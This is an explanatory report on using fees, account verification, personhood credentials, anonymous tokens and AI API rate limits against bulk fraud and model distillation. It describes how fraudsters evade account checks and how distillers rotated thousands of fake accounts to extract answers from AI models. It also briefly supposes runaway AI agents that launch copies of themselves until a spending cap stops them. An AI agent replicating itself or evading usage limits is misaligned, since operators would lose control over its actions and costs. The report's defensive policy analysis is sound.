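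Google had announced in January 2008 that it would stop placing advertisements on names that people repeatedly registered and dropped. In an Associated Press article that Kinderis (2008) forwarded to a mailing list for registrars, the domain-data specialist Jay Westerdal predicted that tasting would stop if Google and Yahoo both withheld advertising. Yahoo, Dell and BMW had also sued registrars over the tasting of trademarked names. Bret doubted Google's decision would matter, because he thought tasters mainly wanted to measure traffic and any revenue during the five days was incidental. The decline before July 2008 suggests the decision did matter, although the lawsuits or the prospect of new rules may have caused some of the decline.

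The sudden fall between June and July is harder to explain without the charge. Google's rule applied to all domain endings, so comparing them also helps separate its effect from that of the charges. In .org, which already had its own fee, deletions fell by only 14% in July, compared with 84% in .com. In .mobi, whose registry did not adopt the second charge until May 2009, deletions rose from 587 in July 2008 to 5,007 in April 2009, and ICANN attributed the high April figure to the delay. These numbers are small, but they support the idea that the charges had an effect of their own. The 99.7% figure still combines that effect with everything else that changed over ten months, including any further effect of Google's policy. It also measures deletions rather than harm, and a taster who stopped returning misspelled trademarks might have kept the best ones for a year.

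### Names that earn more than the fee

Phishers, who imitate trusted websites to steal passwords or money, also register names in bulk. A charge on deletions doesn't affect them, because they pay for a name, use it briefly and let it expire. Rose and Aaron found that deletions during the grace period in 2025 appeared far below the level that triggers ICANN's penalties. Yet 10% of the generic names registered that year, 8.5 million of 85 million, were on security companies' blocklists by May 2026. Rose and Aaron project that the true number of malicious registrations may be nearly twice as high. On an ICANN mailing list, Karl (2026) objected that a blocklist entry is closer to hearsay than to evidence of what someone did with a name.

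Fraudulent names can earn far more than tasted ones. The FBI linked more than 332,000 names to FUNNULL, a company that provided infrastructure for investment scams. American victims of those scams reported losing over $200 million, or roughly $600 per name. The average victim lost over $150,000, enough to pay ICANN's $6.75 charge about 22,000 times.

Nosyk and colleagues investigated which features of a registrar attract phishers. They collected 14,474 names that phishers had registered at 31 registrars between August 2023 and January 2024, along with about 15,400 benign names for comparison. Nearly half of the phishing names cost $2 or less, but some cost much more, such as usps.bar at $69. According to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), the average price was $4.71 for phishing names and $8.62 for benign ones.

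Their first statistical model estimates how the number of phishing names varies across 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. The second estimates whether a given name is malicious or benign, and so tests whether a feature appeals to phishers more than to other customers.

| Feature | Change in number of phishing names | Change in odds that a name is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% | +1.3% |
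| Registration price lower by $1 | +6.6% | not significant |
| Software access for opening accounts or registering names | +401% | not significant |
| Free web hosting | +88% | not significant |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% | not significant |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% | −19% |

The study's abstract attributes the 49% to each dollar off registration fees, and Rose and Aaron repeat it as the effect of a lower price. In the model, however, the 49% is for temporary discounts, while a dollar off the price itself is associated with only 6.6% more phishing names. The first model also has no variable for the overall size of a registrar's business, so software access might be associated with five times as many phishing names partly because large registrars offer it. That would fit the lack of a significant effect in the second model. Free security certificates were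 associated with 81% fewer phishing names, although phishing sites commonly use them, which shows how risky it is to read these figures as causal.

A general surcharge looks expensive compared with the charge on deletions, which cost ordinary buyers almost nothing. If an extra $1 on every generic name in 2025 had reduced malicious registrations by about 6.5%, it would have prevented about 550,000 of them. Buyers of the other 76 million names would have paid $76 million, or nearly $140 for each malicious name prevented. The actual effect could be smaller, because the model compares sellers, and some phishers may choose a cheap seller only because others charge more.

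### Bulk tools and identity checks

Discounts attract bulk buyers even when sellers try to limit them. Among the phishing names that Nosyk and colleagues studied, 4,423 had a discount limited to one name. Such a limit does little if a buyer can keep opening accounts, and four of the 31 registrars let customers create accounts automatically.

Rose and Aaron estimate that criminals bought 88% of the blocklisted names from 2025 in bulk, which means in runs of at least ten names at one registrar, with no more than ten minutes between one registration and the next. The largest run contained 10,848 names ending in .bond, registered over about five hours and 20 minutes at a registrar that had been selling .bond names for about $0.75 each. Low prices do not necessarily lead to this much abuse, however. The .xyz ending added 7.2 million names in 2025, and only 3.8% of them ended up on blocklists.

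The evidence on identity checks is mixed. The "restrictions" in the table combine 14 conditions, from identity documents to membership of a profession, so the 63% is not an estimate for identity checks alone. When China's registry began to require documents and raised the minimum price of a .cn name from about 15 cents to $10, spammers moved to other endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite. That research can't separate the effect of the price from that of the documents. According to ICANN's clarifications, .cn remains among the most abused endings despite its checks, while Denmark's .dk registry, which also verifies identity, reports little abuse. ICANN saw no sign that such measures deterred legitimate buyers, but Nosyk and colleagues thought strict rules might put off people who want to register quickly.

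ICANN is now considering limits on bulk registration. Its policy council voted in December 2025 to start work on safeguards for unrestricted software access, according to ICANN (2026). A later draft no longer focuses on a particular technology and would prevent new or untrusted accounts from registering names at scale until they had shown basic trustworthiness. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, expects this to also restrict AI agents that register names for legitimate customers. The draft doesn't yet define "at scale" or "trustworthiness", and Murphy thinks ICANN couldn't approve a rule before the end of 2027.

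## Accounts tied to phones, documents and bodies

Per-account limits fail when one person can easily open many accounts, as the one-name domain discounts showed. Websites have therefore tied accounts to things that are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. They first used solved puzzles and phone numbers, then identity documents and irises.

### Why one actor can pass for many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two strangers are separate parties when it receives only messages from them. It can trust an authority that vouches for them, test them itself, or rely on participants it has already admitted to vouch for them.

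A test of whether two participants are separate computers has to be a task that two computers could do and one could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. Because computers differ in power, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine that the network must admit can pass for ρ participants. ρ was at least 360 between the Pentium and the Palm Pilot in the debate over email puzzles.

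The network also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass repeatedly under different names. Websites let people sign up at any time, so every sign-up puzzle has this weakness.

Vouching doesn't stop one party from creating many identities. If q existing members must vouch for each newcomer, any q members who collude can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones. Even one weak machine can gain many identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest members and a q of 10, it can satisfy one group of ten after another, using a new name each time, and finish with 1,000 identities.

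Without a central authority, preventing one participant from posing as many would require participants to have nearly equal resources, tests to be coordinated across the whole system, and each newcomer to be vouched for by more members than there are dishonest ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system, leaving a central authority as the only option. But he did not explain how an authority could ensure that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale, and that the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

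Most websites instead rely on identities issued by other organizations. A site that asks for a phone number, for example, relies on phone companies, which will sell one customer several numbers. Douceur warned that this reliance is fragile, because a seemingly unrelated change to the issuer's system can undo the protection. Requiring such an identity makes extra accounts more expensive but not impossible, so the strength of a per-account quota depends on the price of an account.

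### What a false account costs

The cheapest barrier is a CAPTCHA, and hiring people to solve it costs very little. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought solutions from eight services over about five months and signed up as workers at two of them. The services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles. All but one got about 86–89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers' wages fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to 50–75 cents in 2010, as employers expanded hiring from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

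At those wages, people were still cheaper than software. A program that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time would have had to attempt more than 65 million puzzles to become cheaper than people, and websites changed their puzzles long before that. People's price advantage has since eroded, because general-purpose AI agents can now solve some CAPTCHAs without hired help.

Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged as a small charge. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned roughly 0.001 cents per message, so a webmail account that cost 0.1 cents to open paid for itself after about 100 messages. A website could spare most customers its stricter checks by applying them only when an account neared that point. Google was already doing something similar by asking for a phone number when, for instance, one network address opened several accounts.

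Phone verification raised the price of accounts considerably. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse. In their first round of purchases, 1,000 accounts cost $85 to $500, while sellers asked $5 to $8 for 1,000 ordinary Mail.ru or Yahoo accounts. All the purchased accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

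During the study, the price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40% while sellers exploited free internet-telephone numbers. Douceur's warning about borrowed authorities would suggest much the same result. At one stage, a seller could solve a single CAPTCHA and get 25 verified accounts through a chain of free services, which no longer works. That route accounted for 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. In January Google blocked some of the internet-telephone numbers and limited others to one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought accounts again in April, the main internet-telephone carrier's share had dropped from 80% to 12%, but some sellers had moved to services the researchers hadn't seen before.

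The restrictions also affected honest users. Google classed 41% of registrations through that carrier as good. The figure was 91–99% for the most abused Indian and Indonesian mobile carriers, yet Google also limited each number from some carriers in those countries to one account. A one-account limit is hardest on households that share a phone.

*Science* published a much wider survey of prices in December 2025. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks what sellers charge each day for a verification text, the message with a code that a platform sends to a new user's phone. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Average prices for the year to July 2025 appear in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*:

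| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. WhatsApp and Telegram differ from the other platforms in that users can see an account's phone number, so a foreign number looks suspicious and the buyer needs a local one. Platforms' vetting may also affect prices. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, which Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, described as "quite lax compared to others". In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of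 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns drove up demand. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

Strict rules in one country do little to protect its residents on platforms that hide users' phone numbers. A fraudster can reach Japanese Facebook users from an account registered with a British number, at about a fiftieth of the average Japanese price. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended Russian numbers, but they kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain has banned SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that receive verification texts in bulk, and the index could show whether British prices rise as a result.

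These are sellers' list prices, and a verification doesn't always work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Platforms can often recognise virtual numbers, whereas a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. A physical card costs more, but it can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover the cost from the popular ones and sell verifications for the others cheaply. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms, which makes this market relevant to the usage limits that AI companies set. Some sellers don't buy SIM cards at all. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* traced at least one service to thousands of infected Android phones, whose owners were supplying the numbers without knowing it.

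### From the price of an account to the price of a message

These prices can replace the $2 price of a false identity in the invented example. The fraudster in that example makes 0.18 cents per message, and each false account sends 500 messages (100 a day for five days), so dividing an account's price by 500 gives the added cost per message.

| What the fraudster buys | Price | Added cost per message | Messages needed to recover the price |
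|---|---|---|---|
| One solved CAPTCHA, 2010 | 0.1 cents | 0.0002 cents | 1 |
| Cheapest Google account, 2014 | 8.5 cents | 0.017 cents | 48 |
| UK verification, 2025 | 10 cents | 0.02 cents | 56 |
| US verification, 2025 | 26 cents | 0.052 cents | 145 |
| WhatsApp verification, 2025 | $1.02 | 0.204 cents | 567 |
| Japanese verification, 2025 | $4.93 | 0.986 cents | 2,739 |

The fraud is profitable as long as an account costs less than 90 cents. British verifications would reduce the daily profit from $180 to $160, while WhatsApp verifications would cost $204 a day and turn the profit into a loss. If accounts survived for 30 days instead of five, WhatsApp verifications would cost only 0.034 cents per message, and the fraud would be profitable again.

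Old-fashioned spam, by contrast, earns only 0.001 cents a message, so an account that costs 10 cents has to send 10,000 messages to pay for itself, which takes 100 days under the quota. A phone check combined with a quota should therefore remove the profit from bulk advertising of the kind Motoyama and colleagues had in mind.

### One credential per person

SIM farms can always add more cards, so a quota tied to people would be harder to multiply than one tied to phone numbers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a quota might work without revealing who the people are. A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. A government could issue one to each holder of a tax number, or an organisation could verify applicants through biometrics or through people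 who know them.

The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. Issuers therefore ask for some offline evidence, such as a passport that its owner once had to collect in person. Credentials expire or need periodic renewal, so a stolen or sold one doesn't work forever.

When a holder signs up to a website, their software presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a valid credential without revealing anything else. The website receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that site and different on every other site. A second attempt to sign up produces the same pseudonym, so the operator can count accounts per person, or suspend someone, without knowing who they are. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, even if it compares records with the websites.

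Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. This loosens the quota by a known amount. If a website accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could send 500 messages a day under a quota of 100 per credential, and the fraudster in the example would need 200 people at a time instead of 1,000.

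People can still sell or lend a scarce credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a website lets one credential verify unlimited accounts, because people would verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for them. A limit on uses makes each person's help worth less. In the example, 100 messages a day earn the fraudster 18 cents, so the fraudster would pay at most that much to borrow a credential for a day. If the website suspends the holder after five days, the loan is worth at most 90 cents in total. The fraudster would then also need 200 new people every day, or 73,000 a year, and could not use any of them again for the same website.

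That calculation covers only one website. The privacy design prevents websites from linking a person's activity, so by default someone suspended on one site can still use the credential on others. If a hundred sites were equally profitable, a single credential could be worth $90, a tempting sum in many places. Frequent renewal would limit how long a buyer could use it, but everyone else would have to be checked more often too.

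### Lending a credential to an agent

A rule that admits only people would shut out AI agents doing legitimate tasks. Adler and colleagues therefore suggest that credential holders could vouch for agents. The website would know that a person is behind each agent, and could count all of that person's agents together. If an agent caused harm and its owner did nothing about it, the website could stop the owner from vouching for more. An injured party would still not know whom to sue, because the credential hides the owner's name.

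If agents can easily prove that they have a responsible owner, those that have one will tend to do so, and website operators may then become suspicious of agents without a credential. Adler and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the system could work even if it were voluntary. But the suspicion would also disadvantage honest owners who never obtained a credential.

World, an identity company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises and issues a World ID to each person it has not scanned before. Nearly 18 million people in 160 countries had one by March 2026, according to *World ID's Agent Kit offers proof of human backing for AI bots* (2026). That month World launched AgentKit, which lets holders delegate their World ID to agents. It works alongside x402, a system agents use to make payments, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry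 Proof of Human Backing*.

World later demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats through an online shop, limited to one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that running more agents did not get anyone more hats. The test shows that the system can enforce a per-person limit when people use it as intended, but not whether it can withstand determined fraud, because few people would buy or borrow a credential to get a second hat.

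Delegation also needs limits on what the agent may do. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues for a way to grant an agent explicit authority, identify it openly as an AI and restrict its permissions. These restrictions matter for runaway agents because a credential alone only attributes their actions to someone, and a per-person quota contains them only on websites that apply it.

Not every proposal keeps the owner anonymous. A draft posted in August 2026 with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would attach proof that an agent's chain of delegation starts with an identified person whom a biometric check has found to be live and present. The draft is a proposal, not a standard. Such records would make it easier to hold owners responsible than Adler and colleagues' design would, but they would require more trust in whoever can connect the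 record to the person.

### Counting uses without knowing the user

A website can also limit how often people act without identifying them, even by a pseudonym. Privacy Pass, a family of protocols that the IETF standardised in 2024, does this with tokens that work like numbered tickets.

To get a token, a user first passes a check, such as a CAPTCHA, a phone verification or a personhood credential. The user's software then picks a random serial number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number and sends it back, and the software removes the disguise. The user then has a valid signature on a serial number the issuer has never seen.

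An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Each calculation below keeps only the remainder after division by 33, and the issuer's secret number is 7.

1. The software picks the serial number 5 and the disguise 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer signs by raising that 7 to its secret power, also 7, and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The software divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14, which is the signature on 5.
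4. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website will see 5 and 14. Any other usable serial number could have produced the same 7 with a different disguise, so the issuer and the website cannot match their records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the issuer's secret impractical to work out.

To spend the token, the software sends the serial number and signature along with its request. The website checks the signature and looks the number up in a list of spent tokens. If the number is already there, the website refuses the request; otherwise, it adds the number to the list. The issuer can't tell where tokens are spent, but it knows who has collected them, so a user who receives ten a day and has spent them all must wait for more. The website's operator learns that the visitor passed the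 check and had a token left, but not the visitor's name or phone number, or which other tokens the same person has spent.

A limit of 1,000 actions would require 1,000 tokens. Anonymous rate-limited credentials avoid this by issuing one credential that contains a secret, k. For each visit the software computes a tag:

tag = F(k, website, day, i)

Here i is a counter, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know k. The software also proves, without revealing k or i, that the credential is valid and that i lies between 1 and the limit N. Only N different tags are possible for that website on that day, so on visit N + 1 the software has to repeat one, and the website refuses it. Until then, the operator can't tell whether two visits came from the same person or from two different people.

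Cloudflare, which handles security for many websites, proposed credentials of this kind for AI agents in October 2025, and the IETF's Privacy Pass group has been working on specifications. Such credentials suit agents because thousands of customers may run theirs from one company's servers. A limit on each network address would then block all of those customers when one customer's agent made too many requests.

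The counting is reliable, but it doesn't measure how hard the credential was to get. If an issuer gives one to anybody who solves a CAPTCHA, 1,000 credentials still cost about a dollar. Full anonymity also makes misconduct harder to punish. Under Adler and colleagues' design, a website can suspend a pseudonym. If a visitor leaves only unlinkable tags, there is nothing to suspend, so the operator has to wait for the credential to expire or ask the issuer to be stricter with everyone.

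A fixed supply of tokens puts a hard cap on how many actions a runaway agent can take on websites that require them. If the owner gives the agent 20 tokens, it can take only 20 actions on those sites, however often it retries. The cap no longer holds if the agent can collect more tokens by itself.

### People whom the checks exclude or expose

Every check described here excludes some people, such as those who have no passport, share a phone or live far from the nearest place to enrol. The nearly 18 million World IDs cover about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required one would turn away almost everyone. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks could frustrate older people in particular. They also point out that paperwork already keeps many eligible people from getting public benefits, so screening applicants for personhood could reduce fraud but also wrongly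 exclude people.

They respond by proposing several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, and credentials that stay valid when the holder moves or changes citizenship. They think such credentials could even open services to people who now have no digital identity. They also prefer credentials to charging everyone a fee, because subscriptions burden people with low incomes most and do not deter the most profitable fraud. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on issuers reaching the people whom existing systems have missed.

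Tying accounts to identity also reduces anonymity. Checks based on documents or video calls collect far more than the fact that someone is a person, and AI-generated images can increasingly fool them. Adler and colleagues fear that websites overwhelmed by bots will demand legal identities, and they offer personhood credentials as a less intrusive alternative. But the cryptography protects only the credential. A website may still recognise a visitor by the browser, and a government that issues credentials may be able to compel websites to hand over their records. The system would also not be fully voluntary if websites came to treat people without credentials as probable bots.

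Poor people may also be paid to take on risks that others avoid. The phone numbers behind many of the false Google accounts came from the same regions as hired CAPTCHA solvers, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that economic inequality created an opening for abuse. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reports that World built its membership partly by offering cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises. Paying someone to enrol is different from paying to borrow an identity, but both offers appeal most to people who need the money.

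In January 2010 the hundred highest earners at one CAPTCHA-solving service made an average of $47 a month for steady work. To someone earning that much, even 18 cents a day for lending a credential they hardly use could be attractive. If the borrower commits fraud, the owner loses access to the website, possibly permanently. Adler and colleagues' renewal checks and use limits reduce what a borrower can gain, and therefore what they will pay, but they don't compensate an owner who accepts a small payment and later needs the service.

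## Usage limits on access to AI models

Personhood credentials and anonymous tokens work only on websites that check for them. A company that sells access to an AI model is better placed to restrain agents, because every request an agent sends the model passes through the company's servers and counts against a customer's account. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already charge for and limit this use. They do so mainly to cover their costs and ration computing power, but a regulator could try to use the same limits against misuse.

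### What providers charge and allow

Most agents reach a model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests automatically. Providers charge for API use by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one.

A token price works as an action fee, but it applies to the text an agent reads and writes, not to what the agent then does to other people. In the invented example of fraudulent messages, the computation for each message costs a tenth of what the message brings in. Providers would have to raise their prices tenfold to make the fraud unprofitable, and every other user of the model would have to pay the higher price.

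Providers also limit how fast each customer can use a model and how much the customer can spend. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives these figures for November 2026:

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute, newest models | Input tokens per minute, Claude Opus 5.5 | Input tokens per minute, Claude Fable 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million | 1.5 million |
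| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million | 4 million |

The limits apply to a whole organisation, so a customer can't raise them by dividing its work among several projects. Text that the model has recently processed and stored doesn't count towards the input limit. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, the customer can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million.

These limits are far too high to stop the fraudster in the example. Sending 100,000 messages a day takes about 69 requests a minute, less than 2% of what the Start tier allows. The spending cap has slightly more effect. At $20 a day, the fraudster would reach the $500 cap after 25 days, but would stay under the Build tier's cap for the whole month.

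The spending cap is more useful against a runaway agent, because once an organisation reaches it, Anthropic refuses further requests until the next month unless it agrees to a higher limit. An agent that used the full Opus 5.5 allowance on the Start tier for 30 days would process 86.4 billion input tokens. The tier's $500 cap would cover that only if a million tokens cost about 0.6 cents, far less than leading models cost, so the cap would stop the agent much sooner. On the Scale tier, however, a customer that had not set a lower cap of its own could lose $200,000 before the cap stopped the agent.

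OpenAI has three paid tiers and moves customers up automatically as they buy more credit. It also limits how quickly use can grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer using a million input tokens a minute should increase that by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent that kept launching copies of itself would take about an hour and a half to reach ten million tokens a minute. Failed requests also count towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request only uses up its allowance.

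With a subscription, the customer pays a flat monthly fee and gets a quota that refills at intervals, such as every week. Until the quota runs out, each additional action costs the customer nothing.

### Safety, capacity and revenue

Anthropic says its API limits are meant to reduce misuse and manage capacity. OpenAI says its limits are meant to protect against abuse, keep access fair and control the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which mainly harms OpenAI and its customers. Limits set to prevent this can be much too high to protect people from fraudulent emails.

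Anthropic's "Evaluation" tier has a clearer safety purpose. New organisations may start in this tier with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history. Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. ICANN's draft rule for new domain buyers follows the same principle.

The standard limits have risen quickly. *Beyond Training* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. By November the lowest standard tier allowed at least 1,000 requests a minute, and 4,000 for the newest models. The comparison is imperfect because some new customers now begin in the Evaluation tier. Willison's *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* reports that OpenAI had made a similar change for GPT-5, raising the limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic announced one increase in its usage limits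 together with a deal for more computing power. A company that limits usage to ration computing power will raise the limits when it gets more, whether or not misuse has fallen.

Capacity and revenue also motivated Anthropic's restrictions on agents that ran on subscriptions. 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) reports that subscribers used Claude to run OpenClaw, a third-party agent program, around the clock. An estimated 135,000 copies were running when Anthropic barred such programs from its subscriptions in April 2026, citing "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. In June, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for agents, then suspended the plan two hours later. 字母榜 blamed a pricing model based on too low an estimate of agents' usage.

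### What a regulator could require and verify

Existing AI laws contain few rules on how much people use a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but sets no comparable threshold for its use. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, assesses twenty ways to govern models while they are in use. Ansari classes fifteen, including rate limits, as "currently deployable".

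Providers already have the tools to comply with a basic rule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon count the tokens in each request, link requests to an account, enforce quotas and can suspend customers. A regulator could set a minimum standard for each of these practices or order lower quotas for new accounts. In an emergency, it could also order providers to cut quotas to reduce agents' activity, which would require no new equipment.

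Checking compliance would be harder. An inspector could open an account and send requests until the provider refused them, but couldn't tell whether a thousand other accounts belonged to one customer. For that, the regulator would have to rely on the provider's records. Ansari expects that hardware able to prove which model produced an answer will be ready for this use in two to three years, and cryptographic proofs in perhaps five to ten. Both would verify the computation but wouldn't reveal who was behind an account.

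"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider sells or uses the necessary technology. Ansari separately assesses how well each measure would work against people with different resources and roles, and finds rate limits adequate against users with few resources and similarly limited businesses that build on a provider's model. They are only partly effective against better-resourced users and businesses, including states. They are also one of three measures in the taxonomy with any effect on a state that runs its own AI service. Ansari reasons that such a state must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but this reasoning holds only if the state needs a model it can't run itself.

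The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty measures, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

Privacy is another obstacle. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws would allow enough monitoring. Enforcing a quota on one account only requires counting that account's use, but detecting that one customer is using many accounts requires much more information.

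### Extraction through false accounts

The best-documented test of these limits involves distillation, training one AI model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

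Per-minute limits can't have been the main obstacle. Alibaba's total averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which would take 23 minutes at the 50 requests a minute that Anthropic's lowest tier allowed in May. Assuming 10,000 input tokens per exchange, the token limit would have extended that to about six and a half hours, still a tiny part of the period. Under the Start tier's present request limit, one organisation could complete DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in 38 minutes.

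Some accounts were busier than the averages suggest, and some limits probably did matter. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic thought DeepSeek had coordinated its accounts partly to get more requests through. But the ban on Chinese customers and account suspensions better explain why the companies needed so many accounts. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it, and one reseller managed more than 20,000 at once.

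Replacing accounts would have been cheap. Even at $1 each, roughly the price of a WhatsApp verification, 25,000 accounts would have added less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each exchange. The tokens would probably have cost much more.

Using many accounts made the activity easier to detect. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in matching patterns at the same times. Similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow abilities, arrived tens of thousands of times. Technical records also linked some of the traffic to particular employees of the Chinese companies. A customer using a single account would have left fewer such connections, though the volume of requests alone might have attracted attention.

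Extraction continued after it was detected. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The exchanges attributed to Alibaba a few months later outnumbered the February total for all three companies. Because the companies and periods differ, this doesn't establish that extraction was growing, and nobody knows how much there would have been without limits. The evidence that limits help expose extraction is much better than the evidence that they slow it.

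Anthropic supplied these counts and competes with the companies it accuses. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that supports the general account. The three US agencies accused six companies (the four Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They said the companies had targeted versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

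The agencies' three main recommendations were better detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. Lower limits were not among them, but the agencies also advised watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. A limit can therefore help detect extraction even when it is too high to prevent it. If companies change answers, honest customers wrongly flagged as distillers might get worse results without learning why.

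Extraction attacks can also use far fewer queries. Lawfare mentions one on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, a number many legitimate businesses would exceed. A quota low enough to prevent such an attack would also stop those businesses.

### Resale and models on private hardware

Resale weakens a quota because the provider limits each account without knowing how many people use it or whether one buyer is using many accounts. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, and say the Chinese companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Flat-rate subscriptions encourage sharing because one person can use what another leaves of the quota at no extra charge.

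Customers can also use several providers at once. Respan's *OpenAI API rate limits* recommends that honest businesses add a second provider when they outgrow OpenAI's limits. Unless providers pool their records, separate limits at each company don't cap an agent's total activity.

A provider's usage limits don't apply when people run open-weight models themselves. The developers of these models publish the files that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No company counts the requests, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Their use is limited only by the speed of the hardware and the cost of running it.

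Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Extraction may help keep the gap short. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

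Open models' lag of a few months behind the newest models hardly matters for spam, bulk complaints and most mass fraud. Earlier models could already write fluent, personalised text, so someone who reached a limit on the newest model could switch to an open one and lose little. Measures on the receiving end, such as email filters or account quotas, apply whichever model wrote the messages.

The lag between closed and open models matters more when a misuser needs an ability that only the newest models have. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, defenders have six or seven months to find and fix such flaws while providers still control access to that ability. This benefit is temporary and depends on defenders using the time. The lag also matters to distillers, because older open models lack the abilities they are trying to copy. They have to keep using the closed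 model, which gives its provider more chances to detect them.

A runaway agent doesn't choose its model to avoid limits, so a provider's spending cap will usually limit it if the operator has connected it to only one provider. An agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware has no such cap, though the hardware limits how many copies can run.

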